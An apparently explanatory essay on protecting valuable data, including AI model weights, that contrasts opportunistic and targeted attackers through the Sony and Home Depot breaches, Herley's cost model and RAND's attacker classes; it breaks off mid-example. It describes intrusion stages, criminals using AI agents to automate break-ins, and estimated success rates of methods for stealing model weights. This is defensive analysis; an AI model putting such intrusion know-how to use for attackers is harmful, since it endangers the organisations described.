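# Defending high-value data against targeted and opportunistic attackers

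## Two kinds of attacker and two goals for defence

Organisations hold data that other people want, such as payment card numbers, unreleased films, industrial designs and the learned numbers ("weights") that make up a trained AI model. The people who steal such data over computer networks fall roughly into two groups. Opportunistic attackers will take any profitable victim, and move on when a victim is too hard to breach. Targeted attackers want one particular organisation's data and do not accept a substitute. A company can do much to protect itself against opportunists by being a less attractive target than other companies, but to stop a targeted attacker, its defences must withstand the attack itself.

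### The course of an intrusion

Most intrusions run through similar stages. The attacker first needs a way in, which may be a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in how it has been set up. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the software maker's correction. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software maker has a patch. Many attackers deceive people instead. Phishing means sending a message that looks legitimate to get the recipient to click a link or open a file. In spear-phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient, using details looked up beforehand. The attacker may be after credentials (a user name and password) or a chance to plant malware, software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful because the login also requires a second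 proof of identity, such as a one-time code from a phone.

Once inside, an intruder usually installs a backdoor, malware that keeps a way in open if the first connection fails. The backdoor receives commands from a command-and-control server, a remote machine that the attacker runs. The intruder then tries to gain higher privileges, the rights that determine what an account can read or change. Lateral movement is the spread from the first compromised machine or account to others, and exfiltration is copying data out of the victim's systems. Dwell time is the time between a compromise and its detection. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, while a wiper destroys them. A firewall filters traffic between networks, and a red team is a group that an organisation hires to attack it as a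 real adversary would.

### Skill and focus

In *Types of Attack* (January 2012), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew a diagram of attackers with two axes, one for their skill and one for how much they were aiming at a particular victim. The security technologist Bruce Schneier used the same axes, which he called skill and focus, to explain the Sony break-in to general readers in *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked* (December 2014).

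Bellovin used the term "joy hacks" for attacks that involve little skill or focus, in which novices try ready-made tools on anyone they can reach. Schneier wrote that most attacks are of this kind and compared them to background radiation. The attackers can be after money as well as fun. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group of modest ability who used commercial AI services at every step. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators saw no exploitation of flaws in the product. The attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, with no second factor.

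In *Thinking Security*, Bellovin (2014) called attackers who are more skilled but no more focused "opportunistic hackers". They write most viruses and are generally after money, but do not much care whose it is. Schneier gives the example of the thieves who robbed the American retailer Home Depot in 2014.

People tend to forget attackers who are highly focused but have little skill. Bellovin gives the example of a man whose neighbours had called the police about him. He spent weeks cracking their WiFi password, broke into their computers and tried to frame them for serious crimes. The family had defences, but they were the kind meant to stop opportunists. This appears to be the case of Barry Ardolf, whom a federal court in Minnesota sentenced to 18 years in prison, as CBS News reported in *Man gets 18 yrs for WiFi hack, child porn frame*.

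An attacker who is both highly skilled and highly focused is usually called an advanced persistent threat (APT). Bellovin's example is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. The Iranians had correctly assumed that serious adversaries were after the plant, and they relied on an air gap, meaning the plant's network had no outside connection, but they underestimated how strong the attackers were.

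Bellovin matched each region with a different defence. In *Thinking Security*, a later version of his talk, Bellovin (2015) went through the regions again and asked how much a firewall helps in each.

| Attacker | Skill | Focus | Bellovin's defence | Help from a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy hacker | Low | Low | Ordinary care | A lot |
| Opportunistic hacker | High | Low | Patching, switching off unneeded services | Some |
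| Less skilled targeted attacker | Low | High | Staff education and good procedures | Not much |
| APT | High | High | All of these, and luck | None |

In the middle rows, Bellovin rates a firewall as slightly more useful against a skilled attacker with no particular target than against a mediocre one who has chosen a specific target. The mediocre attacker may be an insider, be next door, or come in through a business partner's connection, and in each case the firewall is in the wrong place to stop them.

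### Home Depot and Sony Pictures

The thieves who breached Home Depot entered its network with a supplier's user name and password. Those credentials did not give access to the tills. According to Home Depot (2014), the intruders then acquired higher privileges, moved through parts of the network and installed custom-built malware on self-checkout machines in the United States and Canada. Between April and September 2014 they took about 56 million card numbers, in what Krebs on Security (2014) called the largest retail card breach on record. They also took about 53 million email addresses. Raw Story's *Home Depot says 53 million email addresses were also stolen in data breach* (2014) reports that the company put the cost at about $62 million.

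The attackers were competent. Their malware was new to Home Depot's security partners and designed to evade antivirus software. But nothing about the attack depended on Home Depot. The thieves wanted a large database of card numbers, and in Schneier's words, "Any large retailer would do." Threatpost noted that the attack followed a similar pattern to the one on the retailer Target, which lost 40 million cards during the 2013 holiday season.

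The Sony case began with *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong-un, the leader of North Korea. In June 2014 a North Korean spokesman threatened "a merciless counter-measure" over its release. The journalist Peter Elkind (2015) reported in *Sony Pictures* that a North Korea specialist at the RAND Corporation had already written to the studio's chief executive that the regime would probably explore Sony's computer systems. The specialist says he later warned explicitly that a cyberattack was possible, but Sony denies that he did. The studio spent $550,000 digitally altering images of the Kim family in the film but did little to secure its network.

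In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) described what happened next, using server logs, forensic examination of Sony's machines and searches of about 1,000 email and social media accounts. From 2 September the intruders researched Sony's employees and the film's actors online. One of them, under the name "Andoson David", ran a Facebook page that listed *The Interview* as its only favourite film, and posted links that promised nude photographs of celebrities but led to malware. Another account signed up for a file-sharing service that Sony offered. On 22 September somebody scanned a Sony web server from a North Korean internet address. The Facebook links seem to have caught nobody at Sony, but a spear-phishing email sent on 25 September apparently succeeded. It used the name of a real executive at a real business and linked to a program disguised as a video clip. The next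 day a Sony computer began contacting a server in China.

That left the intruders about two months. Investigators could not fully establish what they did in that time, because the final attack destroyed so much of the evidence. But the malware contained the names of roughly 10,000 Sony computers, along with five scripts apparently written for the studio's machines. To compile that list of names, the intruders must have spent a long time exploring the network.

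On 21 November senior executives received an email demanding money. Three days later a skull and a threatening message appeared on employees' screens, and in about an hour a wiper erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers, by Elkind's count. The attackers, who called themselves the Guardians of Peace, had already copied the studio's data, and over the following three weeks they published nine batches of it: executives' emails, salary lists, more than 47,000 Social Security numbers. They also leaked five films, four of them unreleased. On 16 December they threatened cinemas that showed *The Interview*, referring to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The five big American chains backed out and Sony cancelled the Christmas release. After a public outcry and criticism from President Obama, it released the film online and in some 300 independent cinemas.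 Elkind reported that out-of-pocket costs had reached $41 million by the end of March 2015.

Who carried out the attack was disputed for some time. The FBI blamed the North Korean government on 19 December 2014, in the Justice Department's *Update in Sony Investigation*, citing code similar to that in earlier North Korean attacks and internet addresses shared with them. Many specialists were unconvinced, and some suspected former employees, partly because the attackers had not mentioned the film until 8 December. In 2018 prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who allegedly worked for a North Korean front company (Los Angeles Times, *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack*, 2018). Shields's affidavit is a prosecution document, not a court's finding, but it largely answers the complaint that the government had shown too little evidence. He linked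 the accounts used to prepare the attack to one another and to North Korean addresses, and showed that the people using them were pursuing the film from early September.

Who attacked Sony hardly matters to the question of focus, because a vengeful former employee would have been just as set on Sony as North Korea was. No other studio owned *The Interview*, so breaking into Paramount would not have stopped the film. The attackers did go after other companies, but as well as Sony, not instead of it. In December they sent malware to employees of AMC Theatres, a chain that was due to show the film, and they also targeted Mammoth Screen, a British production company.

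### Relative and absolute security

Schneier argued that if Home Depot's systems had been better protected, the thieves "would have just moved on to an easier target." But against attackers who are both skilled and focused, he said, the outcome depends on whether the victim's security exceeds the attacker's skill, not on how it compares with other companies' security.

Relative security means being a less attractive victim than the attacker's alternatives. Absolute security means being able to withstand a given attacker, whatever other victims exist. Even absolute security depends on the attacker, so a network can have it against Ardolf and still be easy for a state to breach. A defender can lose relative security without changing anything, if its neighbours improve their defences or an attacker appears who wants this victim in particular. Schneier thought his profession was much better at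 relative than at absolute security, and added that expert testers always get in.

We cannot know whether the Home Depot thieves would have moved on from a better-defended company, but Amazon's investigators saw an attacker do so in the FortiGate campaign. AWS reported that when the attacker met hardened systems, "they simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". The attacker's own notes listed obstacles such as patched services and closed ports, and one assessment described a victim's key systems as "well-protected". This is good evidence about low-skill opportunists. It is weaker evidence about skilled thieves, because this attacker could not debug a failed exploit and so had little choice but to leave. The claim that skilled criminals would also leave, even though they could persist, is an inference from effort and reward. Bellovin made the same inference a few months before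 Schneier did, writing that skilled opportunists are dangerous, but "if you're good enough, they'll switch targets".

### What makes a threat advanced and persistent

In its glossary entry *advanced persistent threat* (APT), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can combine several kinds of attack, including physical attacks and deception. Under this definition, the adversary also pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to the defender's efforts to resist, and is determined to keep up whatever level of interaction those objectives require.

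A targeted attacker doesn't need novel code. In *Understanding Advanced Persistent Threats*, Moran (2011) quotes the security specialist Richard Bejtlich, who uses "advanced" to mean that the adversary can use anything from a well-known public exploit to custom research, depending on the victim's defences. "Persistent" means that somebody has given the adversary a mission. Moran describes a spear-phishing campaign of April 2011 that exploited a zero-day in Adobe's Flash software. The malware it delivered was ordinary, and he thought a knowledgeable administrator would probably have spotted it. He was impressed instead by the staffing. When he let the malware infect a laboratory machine, a human operator connected within 49 minutes, opened three sessions, searched the disk and the surrounding network for under two and a half minutes, and then uninstalled the malware and left. Moran concluded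 that the operator was looking for specific items and that this machine held none of them. One laboratory session is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is consistent with an organisation that has people on shift.

Persistence matters more than novelty because a targeted attacker keeps trying after a defender succeeds. An opportunist who is blocked once often gives up, whereas a targeted attacker learns from the failure. A patch stops an exploit from working on the machines that receive it, but it does not change the attacker's mission. Groups of this kind plant several footholds so that they keep the others if one is discovered, and when the victim removes them all, they launch a new round of attacks.

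Victims can also benefit from blaming an APT. Bellovin warned in 2012 that any prominent company that suffers a break-in wants to do so, and Moran reported a widespread feeling that people used the term for whatever defenders had failed to stop. In 2011, for example, intruders took personal information on 77 million customers from Sony's PlayStation Network. A Sony executive told Congress that the breach was "highly sophisticated", but British regulators found that the company could have prevented it, and fined it. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the investigator the studio had hired called the attack unprecedented and stressed that standard antivirus software could not have detected the malware. Wheeler (2014), in *Sony Pictures, Lax Security, and Passwords*, replied that most new malware gets past antivirus software at first. He pointed to a US government alert, evidently about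 Sony, that described a worm that spread by guessing passwords, and to researchers at Cisco who had found the attack software full of bugs. The studio's email had no two-factor authentication, and staff kept administrators' passwords in unprotected files with names like "Computer Passwords".

The attack on Sony is the standard example of high skill and high focus, but it clearly demonstrates only the focus. Sony's defences were so weak that the attackers did not have to show how much skill they had, and the malware used at Home Depot may have been better made. Wheeler thought the break-in did not require a state's resources, whoever was behind it. Ordinary precautions might still not have been enough, because a state that is blocked at first can commit more resources. It can be true both that a state attacked Sony and that Sony left its passwords unprotected, and the first does not excuse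 the second.

### Positions on a scale

Most attackers fall somewhere between the corners of the diagram. A criminal gang can be highly skilled and still not care whom it robs. In 2026, AWS identified a campaign in which the Interlock ransomware group exploited a critical flaw in Cisco's firewall-management software that let an outsider run code with full control of the device. This took skill, but any organisation running the software was a potential target. Attackers also vary in how focused they are. Bellovin noted that thieves had worked out that little-known payment processors were worth robbing. Those thieves were more selective than someone scanning the whole internet, but much less selective than an attacker set on breaching Sony.

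The same group can also carry out both targeted and opportunistic attacks. According to Shields, the group behind the Sony attack stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 and tried to rob many other banks, with potential losses from those attempts of well over $1 billion. Money from any bank would have served its purpose. He also attributed WannaCry to the group. This ransomware worm spread to computers around the world in May 2017 and did serious damage to Britain's National Health Service, which nobody had picked out as a target. A group may be equally skilled in every attack, but how focused it is on a particular victim depends on the attack, so a company that knows who its attackers are does not yet know whether they would settle for another victim.

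## Why opportunists pass over the harder victim

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet in any given year most of them come to no serious harm. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote several papers about why. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he explained it in terms of what attacks cost and what they earn. The same reasoning explains why a thief would leave a well-defended company alone.

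In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley pointed out that not every internet user can face an attacker who tries every attack he knows until something works. Security textbooks often start with such an attacker, Mallory, and one defender, Alice, who then has to block every attack. But the internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each and would have had to choose among them.

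### Gain and cost

An attacker who wants money will attack only if E{G} − C > 0. G is the gain from an attack, and E{G} is its average over all attempts, including failures. C is the cost of an attempt, including finding the victim and turning what is stolen into money. A defender can make an attack unprofitable by lowering its chance of success, raising its cost or holding less that is worth stealing, and none of these has to be done perfectly.

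If attacks were free or the gain were infinite, the condition would not rule out any attacks, and Alice would again have to block everything. Herley thought neither was true of crime for money. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and we would expect far more spam than we see.

How an attack's cost grows with the number of victims matters as much as the cost itself. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. Phishing is scalable because a criminal with the infrastructure in place pays hardly more to send ten million emails than five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's 2010 talk. Viruses and worms are scalable too. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of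 victims, because somebody has to research each one, telephone them or get physically close to them.

Herley concluded that everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, because those attacks reach everyone. But most types of attack are not scalable, and most people never encounter most of those. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which he wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. A thief who happened to know the name could rob that customer. But finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so the customer may go unharmed for years with a terrible password.

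### Finding a victim worth robbing

Attackers who spend effort on individual victims profit only if they pick the right ones. Herley calls a victim viable if the attack would succeed and would bring in more than it costs on average. Attackers can't observe viability directly, so they have to guess from signs such as an address, an occupation or, for a company, its size and the software it runs.

Suppose that 1 potential victim in 10,000 is viable and a thief needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed. In Herley's notation, the density of viable victims, d, is 0.0001, and the success rate the thief needs, T, is 0.05. The thief has to find signs that are T/d = 500 times as common among viable victims as among the rest.

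In a population of a million companies, 100 would be viable. If all 100 show the sign, and so does one in 500 of the others, the thief has about 2,100 candidates, of whom roughly one in 21 will pay. That share is very slightly too low, because T/d only approximates the required ratio, which is 526.

Signs this good are hard to find. Herley compared the thief's problem with medical testing, which has decades of research behind it. In the study he cites, mammograms were positive about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. To do better, a criminal must first find many viable victims to learn from.

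A thief can attack only the companies with the strongest signs of being viable, but will then miss most of the viable victims. Herley considered a case in which 1 target in 100,000 is viable and the thief needs 1 attack in 10 to succeed. With the classifier he used as an illustration, the thief could profitably attack fewer than 1% of the viable victims. So when viable victims become rarer, the thief can also profitably attack a smaller share of them. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of the paper, lists as a main point that a tenfold fall in the density of profitable targets generally cuts the attacker's return by more than tenfold.

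One of Herley's figures is wrong, but his conclusion still holds. He wrote that signs which give a 90% chance of finding a viable victim when 1 in 100 is viable give only a 0.09% chance when 1 in 100,000 is. He treated the chance as proportional to the density of viable victims, which is a good approximation only when the chance is small. For the chance to reach 90% when 1 in 100 is viable, the signs have to be 891 times as common among viable victims as among the others. With the same ratio and a density of 1 in 100,000, Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9%, ten times Herley's figure. That is about one success in 113 attempts, still too few for a thief who needs one in 20.

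The thief also has to turn access into money, and Herley thought people greatly underestimated how hard this was. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who pass the money on in a form the bank can't take back. Mules are scarce, so stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts they opened. A network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

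This is the most outdated part of the argument. Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, saying it works best on people without good backups. Thieves have since turned to extortion, which makes the victim an obvious buyer for stolen data. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches studied, although 69% of ransomware victims did not pay.

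Criminals also avoid searching for victims themselves by buying access from someone who already has it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. Often one group had broken in and handed the access to another.

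### A choice between two firms

In an invented example, firms A and B each hold data worth $100,000 to a thief. Firm A has weak defences, so an attempt costs the thief $5,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. Firm B has stronger defences, so an attempt costs $20,000 and succeeds 5% of the time.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 5% |
| Expected gain | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of an attempt | $5,000 | $20,000 |
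| Expected profit | $25,000 | −$15,000 |
| Cost after a tenfold fall | $500 | $2,000 |
| Expected profit after the fall | $29,500 | $3,000 |

At the original costs, the thief robs A and leaves B alone. One in 20 attempts on B would succeed, but the thief would lose an average of $15,000 per attempt. B would be safe from this thief even if A did not exist, because the thief would do better by doing nothing than by attacking B.

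Now suppose every cost falls to a tenth of what it was. B's defences still stop 19 attempts out of 20, but they are no longer enough to deter opportunists, because attacking B now makes an average profit of $3,000.

A thief who can manage only one attack at a time will go to A first, because A is still worth almost ten times as much, but one who can run hundreds at once has no reason to leave B out. To become unprofitable again at the new cost, B would have to push the thief's chance of success below 2% or hold data worth less than $40,000 to a thief.

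The example assumes that the thief's whole cost falls tenfold, and whether B is worth attacking depends heavily on that assumption. If $8,000 of the original $20,000 pays for work that gets no cheaper, the new cost is $9,200 and the thief still loses $4,200 on an average attempt. B remains unprofitable as long as at least about $3,300 of the original cost stays the same.

### What AI has made cheaper

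The best public evidence on why opportunists pass over harder victims comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on criminals and spies who had used the company's Claude models. One case, GTG-50014, involves "smash-and-grab opportunists", Anthropic's term for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

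These thieves needed very little effort to search for viable victims. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million different Android apps, take them apart and scan the code for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. The operator's system tested what it found and sent the passwords and keys that worked to a chat group. Herley's thief has to guess from indirect signs who might be viable, but a working key is close to proof. The company's size and fame don't matter, because nobody picked the company. Not all of this is due to AI, since the scanner was TruffleHog, an ordinary tool for finding keys in code.

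AI did more of the work after the break-in. Intruders used to spend time learning how each company's systems worked. Anthropic found that the intruders often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, and it examined the system, wrote the necessary scripts and kept going until it was done. In one case, the intruders went from a single stolen developer's token, a string that works like a password, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

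This is the kind of labour that made attacks non-scalable in Herley's model. Anthropic's conclusion that "security through obscurity" no longer works is consistent with that model. A small company with a strange, badly documented network used to be tedious to rob, which helped deter attackers.

Some of the thieves did not pay for the AI they used in their attacks. They accessed AI services with keys stolen from their victims, in one case for about three weeks.

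None of this gives us a figure for firm B. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable ones, not typical misuse, and it can see only what people do with its own models. It did not measure how much the same thefts would have cost without AI. We know less about whether AI has made it easier to get paid. The thieves still had to threaten their victims, wait, and find buyers when the victims refused to pay.

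An effect might also show up in how quickly attackers exploit newly published flaws. Once a flaw is public, anyone can study the description or the patch, write an exploit and use it on whoever has not yet updated. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that Rapid7 saw attackers speeding up what they already did, with no transformation in their "intent or sophistication".

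The figures for the first half of 2026 are more mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) used a broader list kept by the security company VulnCheck. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in the previous two years, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. The share that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. Garrity concluded that the impact of AI had been "real but modest".

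That may already be out of date. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was "measurably changing the pace" of both discovery and exploitation. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a developer whose AI agents had found an exploit before the public patch existed, working from only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. This is only one anecdote, but if criminals can do the same, they could have an exploit before a patch is published, and a company can't protect itself just by installing patches promptly.

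Meanwhile, defenders are patching more slowly. Help Net Security reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon blamed the growing number of flaws. A company that has kept patching at the same speed is now further ahead of other companies, even though thieves may have more time-saving tools.

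Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. Kutscher wrote that the company did not consider that the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

This is strong evidence that AI has not replaced the old ways of breaking in, but weaker evidence about the cost of attacks. The thieves in Anthropic's cases mostly got in with stolen credentials, which an investigator would record as an ordinary failure whether a person or an AI agent had found the password. The periods also barely overlap, since Mandiant's data cover 2025 and Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. The most plausible reading of both is that AI lets criminals exploit the same old mistakes at more companies. If so, correcting those mistakes is still the right response, and a company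 that doesn't is more likely than before to be breached.

### Where the thief goes next

Precautions that merely send a thief from one firm to another benefit the first firm but not society. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998), a study of car theft, distinguishes between precautions that criminals can see, such as barbed wire, and those they can't. Visible precautions may shift crime to people who lack them, while hidden ones may protect everybody because criminals don't know whom to avoid.

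Ayres and Levitt's example was Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police switch on after a theft to follow the car. Lojack makes stealing any car riskier and leads the police to the workshops where thieves break cars up for parts, but a car that has it is no less likely to be stolen than the one parked next to it. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston after Lojack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles. Other things may have contributed to those falls. Ayres and Levitt themselves estimated that every three Lojacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. The buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people bought it.

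In Mexico, the same device was a visible precaution, because Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in certain states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the theft risk of those cars fell by 48%, and that 18% of the reduction moved to the same models in states without the scheme. His earlier working paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), had estimated that most of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. By the published estimate, visible protection pushed some thefts onto other owners, but most of the prevented thefts did not reappear among unprotected cars of the same models.

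The thieves who did move chose the closest substitute. In the working paper, Gonzalez-Navarro found no significant increase in thefts of other cars within the states that had Lojack. Similarly, we expect thieves who fail to steal card numbers from one retailer to try another retailer, not a film studio.

Companies take both kinds of precaution. Anyone who scans a company's network from outside can see whether it has closed its unused ports, but not whether it uses decoys. Herley suggested that banks create phantom accounts that look promising but contain nothing, so that thieves waste effort on them. In the example of a million companies, about 2,100 showed the sign the thief was looking for, and 100 of those were viable. Adding another 2,100 convincing decoys would halve the thief's success rate, from one in 21 to one in 42. This would protect all the viable companies, including those that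 had not paid for decoys.

The comparison with cars is limited because a car thief can drive only one car at a time and must choose, while a criminal can send a scalable attack to everybody. If the attack fails against one victim, the criminal doesn't move on to another, because the attack has already reached both. Displacement matters when each victim takes effort, and criminals have less need to choose between victims as AI takes over more of that effort.

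### When other companies improve

A company becomes relatively less secure when its neighbours improve their defences. After costs have fallen tenfold, firm A is worth $29,500 to the thief and firm B $3,000. Suppose A then improves its defences so that only 3% of attempts succeed. If an attempt still costs $500, A's value to the thief falls to $2,500, and B becomes the better victim without having changed anything.

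Attackers also respond to better defences by changing their methods while keeping the same victim. Kutscher reports that as automated email filters improved, phishing by email fell to 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Phishing by telephone rose to 11%, with callers persuading IT help desks to let them past two-factor authentication. A company whose email filter made it a harder target than its peers may be an easier one if its help desk will reset a password for any convincing caller.

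### Shared suppliers

Thieves can often reach a company's data through a supplier without getting through the company's own defences, a route the argument so far has left out. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up 60% in a year. Anthropic describes one ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a company that provided software over the internet and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In another case, the intruders reached thousands of customers.

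Even excellent security would not have helped those customers much, because the thief never had to attack them directly. If it costs $50,000 to break into a supplier with 200 customers, the thief pays $250 per customer, so the $20,000 it would have cost to attack firm B directly no longer matters.

A supplier also needs much better defences than any one of its customers to be equally unattractive to a thief. If the data it holds for each of its 200 customers is worth $100,000 to a thief, the total is worth $20 million, and a 5% chance of getting it is worth $1 million. An attempt on the supplier would therefore have to cost the thief more than $1 million to be unprofitable, whereas a cost of $20,000 was enough to protect firm B at the original prices.

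## Working out who would want the data

An organisation can't choose between relative and absolute security until it knows who might attack it and what they would be after. It can work this out by asking four questions:

1. What data does it hold, and where?
2. Who would gain from stealing, publishing or destroying each item?
3. Could that attacker get the same value from another victim?
4. What would a theft cost, and could anyone undo it?

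Being better defended than other potential victims is usually enough if the attacker would accept any of them. But if the attacker specifically wants this organisation's data, its defences have to withstand the attack. The cost of a theft shows how much protection is worth paying for. If a theft can't be undone, more of the organisation's effort has to go into preventing it.

An item's value to its owner is a poor guide to who else would gain from it. *Cyber Prep 2.0* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2017), a planning method from the American research organisation MITRE, points out that a company's phone book can be worth more to an attacker than to the company, because a spear-phisher can use the names in it to write a convincing email. It also suggests asking how surprised a reasonable person would be to learn that a particular kind of attacker had struck. By that test, an attack from North Korea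 should not have surprised anyone at Sony Pictures.

Attackers who want the same data can differ in whether another victim would do. A thief who steals a hotel's guest records for the card numbers could rob any other hotel instead, but an intelligence service that wants to know where a particular diplomat slept last month needs that hotel's records. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* rates this on a five-step scale, separate from its scales for an attacker's capability and intent. At the lowest step, the attacker may have no particular organisation in mind. At the next, the attacker picks a class of valuable organisations and looks for "targets of opportunity within that class", as the Home Depot thieves did with large retailers. From the middle step upwards, the attacker persistently pursues specific organisations, so being more secure than similar organisations no longer helps.

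### RAND's five classes of attacker

To plan defences that can withstand an attacker, the defender needs to know what that attacker is capable of. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs them with five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. Each class covers operations roughly comparable to what a particular team could do with a given amount of time and money.

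| Class | Team | Time | Budget | What the team starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
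| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, and state resources |

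OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grudge, who have much less money and skill than criminal gangs but already have access. RAND put both in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The classes describe operations, and one group can mount operations in several of them. RAND places a capable hacker group's untargeted or low-priority attacks in OC2, even if the group would reach OC3 when it tried harder. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A company that expects a state to attack it therefore also has to consider how highly that state would prioritize it as a target.

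The maximum budget rises only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The more important change at OC4 is in what the attacker can do. RAND asked experts to rate 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. For some of these methods, the table gives the estimated chance that a single operation would succeed.

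| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large supply of zero-days | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
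| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These are not the chances of stealing the weights, because RAND counted any step that brought the attacker closer as a success.

An OC3 gang is already very good at deceiving staff and may well find a zero-day. An OC4 attacker has many zero-days, so losing one to a patch is a small setback. It can also intercept communications, and its operators have legal cover, so they worry less about arrest than criminals do. Eight of the 38 attack methods have at most a 20% chance of working for OC3 but a higher chance for OC4.

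States also pay less per attack than outsiders might expect, because a state that already has an exploit can use it again at little extra cost. In Herley's model, it has already paid most of C. Even if an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, a state that has one may therefore find it worthwhile to attack a defender whose data are worth less than that.

By these estimates, an air gap usually stops OC4 attackers but usually fails to stop OC5 attackers. OC5 attackers are also much more likely than OC4 attackers to get past guards and locks, and they have had decades to put people and equipment in place.

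### Three assets in one company

Suppose an AI company sells subscriptions to its model and also runs a biology laboratory. It holds its customers' card numbers, an unpublished dataset from the laboratory's experiments, and the weights of one of the world's leading AI models.

Any thief who can sell card numbers would gain from the customer database, and thousands of other companies hold similar ones. A theft would be expensive and embarrassing, but the stolen numbers would be worth little once banks cancelled the cards. Relative security is therefore enough, and the company should aim to make the database unprofitable for OC1 and OC2 attackers and a worse target than other databases for the OC3 gangs that steal cards wherever they can.

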